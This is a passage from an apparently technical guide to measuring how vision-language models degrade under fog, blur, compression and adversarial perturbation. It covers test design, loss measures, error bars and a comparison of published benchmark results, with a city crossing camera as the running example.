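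POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, also has an "adversarial" part. It uses unaltered photographs, and its questions are about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown, such as a fork when the picture has a plate. The plain CLIP model whose score fell to almost nothing under attack scored 84.9 out of 100 on this part. A deployer who reads that a model passed an adversarial test should therefore check who chose the images or changes, and whether they chose them to defeat that model.

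### Two assurance cases

An assurance case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For natural degradation, it needs a list of the conditions at the site, their frequency and severity, and the model's accuracy in each. The overall average is not enough, because in the 93.9% example the model could fail on every foggy image and *R*ₙ would still be 93.1%. Rare conditions need their own samples, since 1,000 random images from that site would include only about 20 with fog. The case must also include the system's operating limits, evidence of what happens outside them, and an analysis of many cameras failing together. Someone has to check the frequencies again when the camera, its settings or the surroundings change.

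The case that a model can withstand attacks starts with a description of who might want it to fail, what they know about it and which inputs they can alter. Without that description, a limit on pixel changes such as 8/255 is only a convention. It doesn't cover someone holding a misleading sign up to the camera. The case also needs evidence about the rest of the system, such as whether an outsider could replace an image before it reaches the model.

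An unsuccessful attack does not prove that no attack would work. At the same bound of 8/255, the plain CLIP model in Malik and colleagues' 2026 study answered 26.3% of one set of questions correctly under a simpler attack and none under a stronger one. A measured score is therefore an upper limit on *R*ₐ. The tests should include attacks by specialists who know the defence, and the deployer should repeat them when the model or the defence changes.

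Passing an adversarial test doesn't show that a model can handle natural degradation, or the reverse. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik et al.) reports that a strong attack at 4/255 left plain CLIP with a caption score of 3.6 and Robust-LLaVA-G with 76.6, yet plain CLIP lost far less of its score in simulated fog. For the foggy crossing, choosing the model with the better attack score could therefore make the system less safe. If attackers can also reach the camera's images, the city needs evidence of how the exact model it plans to use performs under both fog and attack.

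## Designing a robustness test and measuring the loss

Suppose a city wants to know whether a VLM can tell if someone is waiting at a foggy crossing. It can't find out from a published fog score, which was measured on other images and questions, and usually on a different kind of fog. The city needs to run its own test, and it should decide beforehand what result would be good enough.

### Building the test

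The test starts with a written list of the conditions in which the model has to work. For the crossing, these might be fog with visibility down to 60 metres, street lamps as the only light, cyclists at up to 8 m/s, and a link that sometimes falls to 400 kilobits per second. The list should also give the questions the model will receive and what the system should do outside the limits, such as returning the signal to a fixed timer. Some test images should come from just beyond each limit, because the system will sometimes operate there when its visibility estimate is wrong.

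The most valuable images are real ones from the installed camera, collected over several seasons, but they can be hard to label correctly. In thick fog, the person labelling a frame may not see the man either, and if labellers discard every frame they can't judge, the test loses its hardest cases. The city can avoid this by asking a volunteer to stand at marked places on the kerb at recorded times. The volunteer can repeat the positions on a clear day, which gives roughly matching pairs of clear and foggy images. The test also needs frames of an empty kerb, since a model that always answers "yes" would otherwise score 100%. Misses and false alarms need separate scores.

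Simulated images can cover conditions that do not occur during the collection period, such as very thick fog. The city should first test the simulation on a condition for which it has real images. If real fog at a visibility of 100 metres lowers the model's score by 15 points and simulated fog at the same visibility lowers it by 4, the simulation is not a safe guide to the model's performance at 60 metres.

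Severities should come from measurements at the site. Saxena and colleagues ordered theirs by how strong the changes look, and set JPEG quality to 80, 50 and 20. If the camera at the crossing uses quality 35 on a typical evening and 15 on the worst ones, the test should use those levels. Unlike a label such as "high", the median, 95th percentile and worst recorded value also indicate how often each level occurs.

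A test that combines degradations should apply them in the order they occur: fog, blur, sensor noise, the camera's processing, compression and resizing. If the test adds noise first, fog that lets 14% of the image through reduces a noise level of 10 brightness steps to 1.4. Even a test of single corruptions can combine them unintentionally. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also have slight compression damage.

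Four degradations with four levels each, including "none", give 256 combinations, most of which will never occur at the crossing. The city can find realistic combinations in its logs by taking the visibility, exposure time and bitrate recorded in the same minute. It should also test each degradation alone. If fog lowers the score by 8 points, compression by 3 and both together by 20, then 9 points of the loss come from their interaction, which separate tests would miss.

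The prompt, answer format, model version and image settings must stay the same throughout the test. When Saxena and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reply with only the letter of the correct option, it scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro images and lost about 0.5 points on average under corruption. When they asked it to think step by step, it scored 42.0% and lost 3.1 points. The test should therefore use the prompt the finished product will use. If the product allows the model to answer "I can't tell", the test should allow it too and count those answers separately.

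Control runs can reveal faults in the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and positive controls, which have a known effect. For the crossing, the city could run the clean images twice, then run black images in their place. If the two clean runs differ by two points, a two-point drop in fog is no larger than the variation between runs. If black images barely reduce the score, the questions hardly test vision.

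### Generic suites and DeepBench

A generic suite applies the same corruptions whatever the use. Examples include ImageNet-C, the set of 49 image changes that Saxena and colleagues assembled, and the suite in Qiu et al. (2025), *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, with 40 corruption types and 34 low-level capabilities. Such suites let a deployer compare many models from published results, and they can uncover problems that nobody at the site would have thought to test. However, their averages give snow the same weight for a street camera as for one inside a warehouse.

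*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann et al., 2025) presents DeepBench, a program that chooses image corruptions to suit a particular domain. The user describes the domain in words, and a language model, by default OpenAI's older GPT-4o, selects corruptions from a fixed list and explains each choice. Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated the request ten times for each of six domains, including driving, medicine and satellite images, and kept the corruptions that a majority of the runs selected. For example, GPT-4o chose cloud for satellite images, and it never chose rain for medical images.

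The researchers checked GPT-4o's selections against a short list of corruptions that should always or never appear in a domain, and found no violations. But the list covers only obvious cases, such as no rain in X-rays, so the result shows that GPT-4o avoids absurd choices, not that it finds the hazards that matter. The researchers also prompted GPT-4o for data augmentations, which are changes to images that help in training, rather than for degradations that occur in the field. For example, GPT-4o recommended mirroring photographs of faces to make a dataset more diverse, but cameras rarely mirror images by mistake.

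The example prompt lists 16 corruptions but omits fog, JPEG compression and resizing. These are three of the main degradations at the crossing, and DeepBench could not have selected them unless someone had added them first. The experiments also cover only CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, which match an image to one of several given labels and do not write answers.

DeepBench's most useful feature for a deployer may be a measure that needs no correct answers. The label flip probability is the share of corrupted versions of an image for which the model's answer differs from its answer to the clean image:

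FP(*x*) = (1/*K*) · Σ [*f*(*cₖ*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to the image *x*, *c*₁ to *c*_K are the *K* corruptions, and the bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. Across the models and domains, the correlation between this measure and accuracy ranged from −0.75 to −1.00, so accuracy generally fell as flips increased. A deployer could calculate this measure on thousands of unlabelled frames. However, it counts both corrections and new mistakes as flips, and a model that outputs "empty kerb" for every image has a flip probability of zero even when that answer is wrong.

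The city can reasonably use a generic suite to shortlist models and look for surprises. A language model can help draft the list of hazards, but someone who knows the site has to correct it. The city should base its final decision on its own images.

### Measures of loss

In the formulas below, *A* is accuracy, *E* = 1 − *A* is the error rate, and *c* is a corruption at one severity. Saxena and colleagues use all of these measures. Their 133 settings are 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven changes without severity levels, such as turning the image upside down.

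| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, Δ(*c*) | *A*(clean) − *A*(*c*) | How many of the remaining correct answers need no image |
| No-image baseline | *A*(no image) | Whether the model guesses in the same way when it has a bad image |
| Visual gain, VG | *A*(clean) − *A*(no image) | Questions on which the image misleads the model, because they cancel out others on which it helps |
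| Relative corruption error, RCE | Δ(*c*) / VG × 100% | The number of points lost |
| Mean corruption error, mCE | For each corruption type, the sum of *E* over severities divided by the same sum for a reference model, then averaged over types | Whether the model already made those errors on clean images |
| Worst-case drop | The largest Δ(*c*) | How often that condition occurs, and the results in all others |
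| Severe-failure rate | Share of settings with Δ(*c*) > 0.1 × *A*(clean) | How far each drop exceeds the threshold |

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench show how much these measures can differ. Its clean accuracy is 90.2% and its visual gain is 48.2 points, so its no-image baseline is 90.2 − 48.2, or 42.0%. The worst of the 133 settings is the strongest version of a corruption that enlarges the image, which lowers accuracy by 30.2 points to 60.0%. The relative corruption error is

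RCE = 30.2 / 48.2 × 100% ≈ 63%

The model keeps two thirds of its original accuracy, but it could have reached 42.0% without any image, so only 18 of the 48.2 points that the image contributed are left. An RCE of 100% would mean that the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image, and a higher value would mean that it does worse.

The result depends on the choice of floor. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChEF*, use a similar ratio, but measure from random guessing instead of the no-image baseline:

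RRM = (*A*(*c*) − *A*(random)) / (*A*(clean) − *A*(random))

They put random guessing on MMBench at 27.6%. Measured from that floor, Qwen3-VL-8B loses 48% of its advantage, compared with 63% by RCE. The no-image baseline is the better floor for judging how much a corruption damages the model's use of the image, because a model can use general knowledge to beat random guessing without seeing anything. That baseline is less reliable if the model refuses to answer when the image is missing.

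The same model's average loss is much smaller, with a mean RCE of 5.2% over all 133 settings, which corresponds to an average drop of 2.5 points. Its severe-failure rate is 5.3%, or seven settings with drops of more than 9.0 points. The 30.2-point drop counts as one severe failure, the same as a 9.1-point drop would, and an 8.9-point drop would not count.

Severe-failure rates are also hard to compare between benchmarks because the threshold for a severe drop depends on the model's clean accuracy. Google's Gemma-3-12B has a rate of 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, but a drop of only 3.3 points counts as severe on MMMU-Pro, where its clean accuracy is 33.0%. The threshold on MMBench is 8.5 points.

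Mean corruption error can make an accurate model look robust. Qwen3-VL-8B has an mCE of 70.8% on MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference, so it seems to resist corruption much better. But on clean images it already makes only 67% as many errors as Gemma, 9.8% compared with 14.7%. Their average drops are almost the same, at about 2.5 and 2.8 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore introduced a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first. For each corruption type, it is

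Relative CE = Σ (*E*(*c*) − *E*(clean)) / Σ (*E*ref(*c*) − *E*ref(clean))

where both sums run over the severities, "ref" marks the reference model, and the final score is the average over corruption types.

The relative score can exaggerate a model's loss if the reference model hardly loses any accuracy. In DeepBench's driving test, ALIGN has an mCE of 1.05 relative to CLIP, so the two make about the same number of errors on corrupted images, but ALIGN's relative score is 10.39. ALIGN started from a higher clean accuracy, 86% compared with 74%, and lost more, but the ratio is so large partly because CLIP's losses were small. A deployer therefore also needs the drops in percentage points. Koddenbrock and colleagues abbreviate the relative score as rCE, which is easy to confuse with the RCE that Saxena and colleagues use.

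All these measures average over questions, so they can hide a serious failure on one kind of question. If a tenth of the questions ask for counting, a 30-point drop on those alone lowers the average by only 3 points. *VisMoDAl* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes examining results by task and by individual image as well as in aggregate.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger set. When each answer is either right or wrong and the *n* questions are independent, the standard error of the accuracy is

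SE = √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*)

Saxena and colleagues used 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions. The standard error is about 1 point for MMBench at an accuracy near 90%, and about 2 points for MMMU-Pro near 35%. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy contains the true value in about 95% of such tests, so a measured 90.2% on MMBench is compatible with a true accuracy of about 88% to 92%.

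Dividing by a small visual gain makes this uncertainty much larger. The smallest Qwen3-VL model gains only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, and its worst drop is 7.4 points. Dividing the drop by the gain gives an RCE of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call corruptions with an RCE above 100% "truly adversarial". But if the two accuracies used to calculate the gain have independent errors, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The same drop would then give an RCE anywhere from about 60% to over 400%.

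#### Whether fixed seeds remove the uncertainty

Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so every run adds the same noise to the same image. In some cases, a weaker corruption did more harm than a stronger version of the same corruption, and they argue that these cases "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance".

Running the test again would give the same results, as they say. But they drew their 869 questions at random from the 4,329 in that part of MMBench, and a different draw would have given different accuracies. A fixed seed also gives each image only one noise pattern, so the results don't average over many.

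Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the answers

Deterministic answers remove the randomness in a model's responses, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, a different set of 100 questions would typically change a model's score by about 5, so the difference of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

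Saxena and colleagues count a reversal whenever accuracy drops more at one severity than at the next higher one, even by a single question, which is 0.12 points on MMBench. Suppose a corruption does no harm at any severity and its three measured drops differ only by chance. If all six orders of the drops are equally likely, five out of six such corruptions would show a reversal, because only one order rises steadily. The reported rates are 30.2% on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, and many of these reversals may be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the largest ones, such as Gemma-3-12B losing 10.7 points under the weakest frosted-glass blur and 5.5 under the strongest.

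#### Comparing question by question

The clean and corrupted runs use the same questions, so a deployer can compare them in pairs. Let *h* be the share of all questions whose answers change from right to wrong, and *g* the share that change from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is *h* − *g*, and its standard error is

SE = √((*h* + *g* − (*h* − *g*)²)/*n*)

Under the strongest JPEG compression, 1.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench changed from right to wrong. If 1.1% changed from wrong to right, the drop is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.5 points when the two runs are paired by question and 1.4 points when they are treated as unrelated samples. Pairing helps less when the drop is large. For the 30.2-point drop, it reduces the standard error only from about 1.9 to 1.7 points.

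Anyone reporting the percentage of answers that changed should state what it is a percentage of. For the 30.2-point drop, Saxena and colleagues give the share of answers that went from right to wrong as 32.4% in one table and 36.3% in another. The second figure is probably a share of only the questions that the model first answered correctly, which would account for most of the difference. *evalci* (2026) provides a free library that makes these comparisons from the result for each question, so deployers do not have to program them themselves.

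#### Related images and varying answers

The formulas above assume independent questions, but a model's answers on frames from the same foggy morning tend to be right or wrong together. If each group has *m* frames and the results for any two in a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 frames from each of 20 mornings and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 15.7. The 1,000 frames then provide about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the standard error is about four times as large as the simple formula suggests. Visiting the site on more mornings therefore helps more than taking more frames on each.

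Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

If the model's answers can vary in the finished product, the test should ask each question several times and average the scores. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. He calculates that asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, and that further repetition can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. Miller advises against making the answers deterministic just to reduce random variation, because this changes the model's behaviour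 and can even increase the variance between questions.

#### Why the largest drop is usually too large

Each measured drop is the true drop plus some error. The largest of 133 measured drops is likely to come from a corruption whose error happened to be positive, so on average it exceeds the true worst drop. If all 133 corruptions were harmless and their errors independent, the largest measured drop would be about 2.6 standard errors.

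For Molmo2-8B, another model in the benchmark, an average corruption turned 2.5% of MMMU-Pro answers from right to wrong and about 2.4% from wrong to right, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. Across 133 settings, chance alone could then produce a worst-case drop of about 2.5 points, compared with the reported 5.6. The true bias is probably smaller than 2.5 points, because all the settings use the same questions and many resemble one another.

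Choosing the setting with the largest measured drop tends to overstate that drop, but for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench this bias is small compared with the drop itself. The worst setting causes a drop of 30.2 points, the second worst 27.0 and the third 14.2. Even if the top two had the same true drop, reporting the larger measurement would overstate it by only about 1 point on average. A deployer can avoid the bias by using half of the questions to find the worst setting and the other half to measure its drop.

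### Weighting by exposure

Mean corruption error gives every corruption type equal weight, whereas natural robustness weights each condition by how often it occurs at the site. If *w*(*c*) is the share of time in which condition *c* occurs, the expected loss of accuracy is

*L* = Σ *w*(*c*) · Δ(*c*)

If fog occurs in 2% of hours and reduces the score by 20 points during those hours, the overall average falls by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points. That is less than the standard error of most tests, so a manager might decide that fog is not worth further work.

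To estimate danger, the city has to multiply each condition's share of time by its error rate and by the chance that an error injures someone. In fog, drivers may not see the man at the kerb in time to correct the system's mistake. Suppose an error is 20 times as likely to cause an injury in fog as in clear air:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | 98% | 2% |
| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
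| Share of all errors | 91% | 9% |
| Relative chance that an error injures someone | 1 | 20 |
| Share of expected injuries | 33% | 67% |

Fog now accounts for two thirds of the expected injuries. Halving the error rate in fog would prevent 34% of all expected injuries but raise average accuracy by only 0.25 points, while halving it in clear air would prevent 16% and raise the average by about 2.5 points. A city that chose between these improvements by average accuracy would therefore choose the one that prevents fewer injuries.

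The factor of 20 is an assumption, so the city should try other values. With these error rates, fog causes more than half of the injuries once the factor exceeds about 10. The shares of time also need care, because they only approximate the shares of people at risk. If fog is most common during the morning rush, 2% of hours could contain 5% of all crossings.

The separate sample for a rare condition such as fog also has to be large. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* independent scenes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of such mistakes is about 3/*n*. The city would need 300 independent foggy scenes without a dangerous mistake to claim a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%.

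## What tests of vision-language models have found

Published benchmarks show which degradations to examine first, but they cannot replace the city's own test. Warping an image lowers accuracy in most of them, while their results for compression and blur conflict.

### Warping, resampling and the rest

VLM-RobustBench, a benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, covers the widest range of recent open models, using 49 types of image change in 133 settings. The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The ICML conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and its abstract gives the same headline figures.

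The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four model families lost on MMBench, the question set that depends more on the image. The values are for models that answered without reasoning first, at the highest severity except where marked.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample" | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic warping | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
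| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Glass blur, lowest severity | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Glass blur, highest severity | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6. Fog, rain and snow were not among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench, at any severity. The fog result offers little reassurance about the crossing, because an even fog overlay does not hide distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does.

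A model lost more than 10 points on MMBench in 58 cases, 38 of which involved resampling or a change of geometry. Latif (2026) found a similar pattern with other models, listing elastic warping, zoom blur, rain and shot noise as the most harmful visual corruptions.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is true across corruption types, since a faint glass blur can reduce accuracy more than heavy compression. Within one type, a stronger setting usually does reduce accuracy more. On MMBench, the average rank correlation between severity and accuracy drop is 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up in severity increased the drop. At the lowest severity, accuracy fell by one point or less in 304 of 378 combinations of model and corruption, compared with 94 at the highest. The correlation is only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, but the drops there are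 smaller, so random variation can more easily change their order.

#### Why mild glass blur costs more than strong glass blur

In VLM-RobustBench, all four model families did worst on the frosted-glass effect at its "low" setting. The ImageNet-C program creates this effect by smoothing the image, swapping neighbouring pixels at random, and smoothing it again. The VLM-RobustBench appendix gives only one changing parameter, the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3 pixels. If the swapping stays the same, the "low" setting leaves the scrambled pixels sharp and the "high" setting blends them together again. The effect would then become less disruptive as the setting rises, which would explain the result.

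If so, this result is weaker evidence that models fail on images that people find easy. It still shows that a model can lose about 8 points to damage that a person might barely notice. In the field, condensation or a scratched plastic cover in front of a camera may cause the most similar damage, although neither swaps individual pixels.

#### What "upsample" does

Enlarging the image causes the largest drop in the benchmark, though it should be harmless because it adds pixels without removing detail. The appendix lists enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 and the word "interpolation", but not what happens to the enlarged image next.

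A loss of around 30 points in every family is hard to explain if the program keeps the whole enlarged picture, because a model with a pixel limit would shrink it back to something close to the original. If the program instead crops the enlarged picture to its original size, the model receives 44% of the scene at the lowest severity, 11% at the middle one and 3% at the highest. The results fit cropping better, although only the code can settle the question. The InternVL models lost 3.8, 17.6 and 30.6 points as the enlargement factor rose, and at the highest severity Qwen3-VL-8B kept little more than a third of its visual gain.

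Whether the benchmark crops the image matters to a deployer. If it does, its worst result would mostly measure missing content, as if a zoom lens had been pointed at the wrong place. If it doesn't, the test would resemble stretching a thumbnail to six times its size before upload, and the result would be a concern for anyone whose software enlarges images. A deployer can check for this problem by running clean images through the product's own resizing step and comparing the model's answers with and without it.

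The results for flips and colour changes need similar caution. Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9, but the scoring keeps the original answer key. If a question asks whether the cup is to the left or right of the plate, mirroring the picture reverses the correct answer, so a model that interprets the mirrored picture correctly is marked wrong. Images in real use can be upside down, for instance when a camera is mounted on a ceiling, but software can turn them back.

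### Reading text, charts and tables

Reading text generally requires a better image than recognising objects does. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested this on 18 systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 812 questions that require a model to read something and then reason about it. There are 482 questions about documents, receipts, handwriting, street text and similar material, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

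A pilot tested 18 candidate corruptions on six models with 100 questions to choose which ones to include. The strength of each chosen corruption was set with LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two images look, so that all of them appeared at four matched levels of visible damage. The table shows the average share of their accuracy on clean images that the models lost.

| Corruption | Loss | Corruption | Loss |
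|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% | Slight rotation | 14% |
| Glass blur | 45% | Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Elastic warping | 31% | Shot noise | 9% |
| Motion blur | 29% | Low contrast | 4% |
| Defocus | 27% | Fog | 4% |
| Snow | 22% | Frost | 2% |

This is stronger evidence than VLM-RobustBench offers that visible damage is not the same as difficulty for a model, because it compares corruptions at matching levels of damage. With only 100 questions, the gap between motion blur and defocus could easily be due to chance, but the gap between pixelation and frost could not. The low figure for fog makes sense for printed text, because black letters on white paper can lose some contrast and stay legible, unlike a dark coat in front of a grey wall.

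For the main test, Cheng and colleagues used glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, snow and a colour shift, each at three levels. They left out pixelation because it quickly makes letters unreadable. In the worst of these 15 conditions, models kept on average 82.6% of their clean accuracy on documents and similar material, but only 67.6% on charts, tables and diagrams. A model that scored 80% on clean images of both kinds would fall to about 66% on the first kind and 54% on the second.

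Degradation may reduce accuracy more on charts and tables, because one misread value can make the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question asks for the sum of ten numbers in a table. If the model reads each number correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right in 82% of cases. If blur lowers the accuracy per number to 95%, that falls to 60%.

The test is weak evidence of how often a scanner or phone would cause such losses. Cheng and colleagues state that they did not aim to simulate real degradation, and they chose corruptions partly for the harm these caused. The 18 candidates did not include JPEG compression, one of the most likely problems for an office that receives documents by email.

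### Why results for compression, blur and noise disagree

Results from MLLM-IC, the benchmark by Qiu et al., seem to contradict those from VLM-RobustBench. On a reduced version with 50 questions for each of its 34 capabilities, 11 models averaged 65.0% on clean images and 60.1% on corrupted ones. Blur did the most harm, lowering the average to 55.1%, followed by compression at 56.2%. Geometric changes did the least harm, at 63.9%.

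The table puts the three benchmarks on one scale, the share of clean accuracy lost.

| Corruption | MLLM-IC, general questions | Cheng and colleagues' pilot, reading | VLM-RobustBench, MMBench, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 14% | Not tested | Under 1% (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5) |
| Blur | 15% | 29% motion, 27% defocus | 8% motion (InternVL3.5) |
| Noise | 11% | 12% Gaussian, 9% shot | 6% to 15% shot, by family |
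| Local warping | 9% | 31% | 27% to 30% |
| Rotation and similar | 2% | 14% | Not among any model's five worst |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks name their categories. MLLM-IC classes rotation and other changes applied uniformly to the whole image as "geometric", and puts local warping in a separate group, which did more damage. VLM-RobustBench also found that elastic warping did much more damage than rotation, though the two benchmarks differ on the size of the gap.

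#### Compression

Severity may explain much of the difference for compression. VLM-RobustBench goes no lower than JPEG quality 20, and the Qwen and InternVL models lose little accuracy on general questions before that point. Qiu et al. divide settings with a fixed range, such as JPEG quality, into five levels, so their strongest compression may be below quality 20. Zhang and colleagues' codec comparison found steep losses in reading at qualities of 1 to 6. None of these results shows where accuracy starts to fall for small print, which an office that scans invoices would need to know.

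The apparent effect of compression also depends on the measure used. In VLM-RobustBench, JPEG at quality 20 turned between 0.8% and 4.3% of answers from right to wrong, depending on the model. In the Qwen and InternVL models, changes from wrong to right offset most of these losses. A deployer who looks only at average accuracy would therefore consider the compression harmless, even though the same document sent twice could produce two different totals.

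#### Motion blur

For motion blur, the task seems to matter more than the severity. The InternVL models lost 0.7, 3.1 and 7.3 points on MMBench with smears of 5, 9 and 15 pixels. Models reading text lost 29% of their accuracy in the pilot by Cheng and colleagues, who then settled on smears of only 5 to 7 pixels for the main test. A smear of 7 pixels leaves a bus recognisable but can merge the strokes of a letter. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different models and images, and a smear of a given length damages a smaller picture more.

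The gap is only slightly smaller when both results are on the same scale. The largest InternVL loss is then about 8% of clean accuracy, well below 29%.

Blur also affects some tasks more than others within a single benchmark. Qiu et al. report that raising blur from the lowest to the highest severity cut DeepSeek-VL's accuracy by 25% on recognising objects and their parts, and by 17% on judging where things are.

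#### Noise and the age of the models

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models Across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (Verma, 2024) found that Gaussian noise was the most harmful change. But in VLM-RobustBench, Gaussian noise is not among the five worst corruptions for any model on MMBench. Newer models might have learned to handle noise.

Model age alone does not explain why some studies find noise harmful and others don't. MLLM-IC allows a partial check of this because it tested old and new models on the same questions about the same images. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, lost 6.4 points to noise, 7.4 to compression and 8.5 to blur, while the much newer Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 8.6, 12.3 and 14.4. Gemini still scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 under every type of corruption, but it did not retain more of its accuracy on clean images.

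The strength of the noise again offers a simpler explanation. Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench has a standard deviation of at most 10% of the brightness range. Its shot noise uses a scale of 25, 10 or 5. If this is the number of photons in a white pixel, as in ImageNet-C, white areas vary by 20%, 32% or 45%. In the earlier example, white objects at the crossing produced 625 electrons at dusk, so they varied by 4%. The shot-noise results would then apply to a scene far darker than the crossing, and the Gaussian results to a more ordinary evening.

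### Physical conditions

All of these results come from images corrupted by software. As a preliminary check on how realistic their corruptions were, Qiu et al. compared 4,913 sharp photographs, real blurred ones and artificially blurred ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts. The distance was 22.9 between the sharp and the really blurred images, and 15.9 between the really and the artificially blurred ones. The artificially blurred images, which Qiu et al. call a faithful imitation, were therefore closer to real blur than the sharp images were, but their distance from it was still about 70% as large. The check did not measure whether models lose the same accuracy on both kinds of blur.

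RoboStressBench, by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to real conditions, with about 7,200 examples of robot scenes, including naturally difficult photographs and edited ones. Only some of its 16 types of difficulty are degradations, such as too much or too little light. Others, such as clutter or an object hidden behind another, would be present even with a perfect camera.

For the edited images, Wu and colleagues also asked the same questions about the originals:

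| Model family | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The size of a model's loss is a poor basis for choosing a model on its own. InternVL3.5 lost almost no accuracy because it could answer almost none of the questions before the images were edited, while Qwen3.6 lost the most and was still the most accurate on the edited images. Losses of 15 to 24 points are much larger than the average drops in VLM-RobustBench, but the edits cover all four groups of difficulty, including hidden objects, so these losses do not measure the effect of bad light alone.

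On the full set, all 16 models did worse when the whole scene was overexposed than when only one region was. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 54.4% with the whole scene overexposed and 65.9% with one region overexposed. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap may not be due to the lighting. If it is, the kind of overexposure that lowers scores more is also easier for a camera to correct.

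The condition that hurts performance most depends on the task. Models were generally worst at locating objects when the objects overlapped or were piled up. On questions about an object's state, such as whether a drawer is open, several models' performance dropped more in bad light than in clutter. A single overall score therefore doesn't suit both a deployer who needs a robot to find a tool and one who needs it to check a valve.

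### Model size, reasoning and commercial models

If the connection at the crossing is poor, the city might prefer a small model that runs on a computer beside the camera. On MMBench, a small model was about as robust as a larger one. Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters scored 88.4% on clean images and lost 26.3 points in its worst setting, while the 30-billion version scored 90.7% and lost 29.4. Both had a severe-failure rate of 3.8%.

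Small models look worse on RoboStressBench, where the same two Qwen3-VL models scored 43.2% and 55.9%. But the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored lower than the 4-billion-parameter version, at 29.9% against 32.1%. These scores depend on both accuracy on clean images and robustness to degradation, so they show which model is more accurate on difficult scenes, but not which one loses less accuracy. They also don't show the effect of reducing the precision of a model's parameters to fit it on a small device. The city would have to test that exact version, because the losses from lower precision and from fog may not simply add up.

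Reasoning before answering improves accuracy on clean images but helps little on badly degraded ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length, scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version answering directly. At the strongest "upsample" setting, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 26.9% and 26.3%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with charts and tables. The reasoning models they tested had the highest accuracy on clean images, but some kept as little as 57.9% of it in the worst condition.

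#### How to read the commercial results

GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% on RoboStressBench and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, both below the best open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, at 58.1%. Two features of the scoring make these scores a poor guide to how well the models cope with degraded images.

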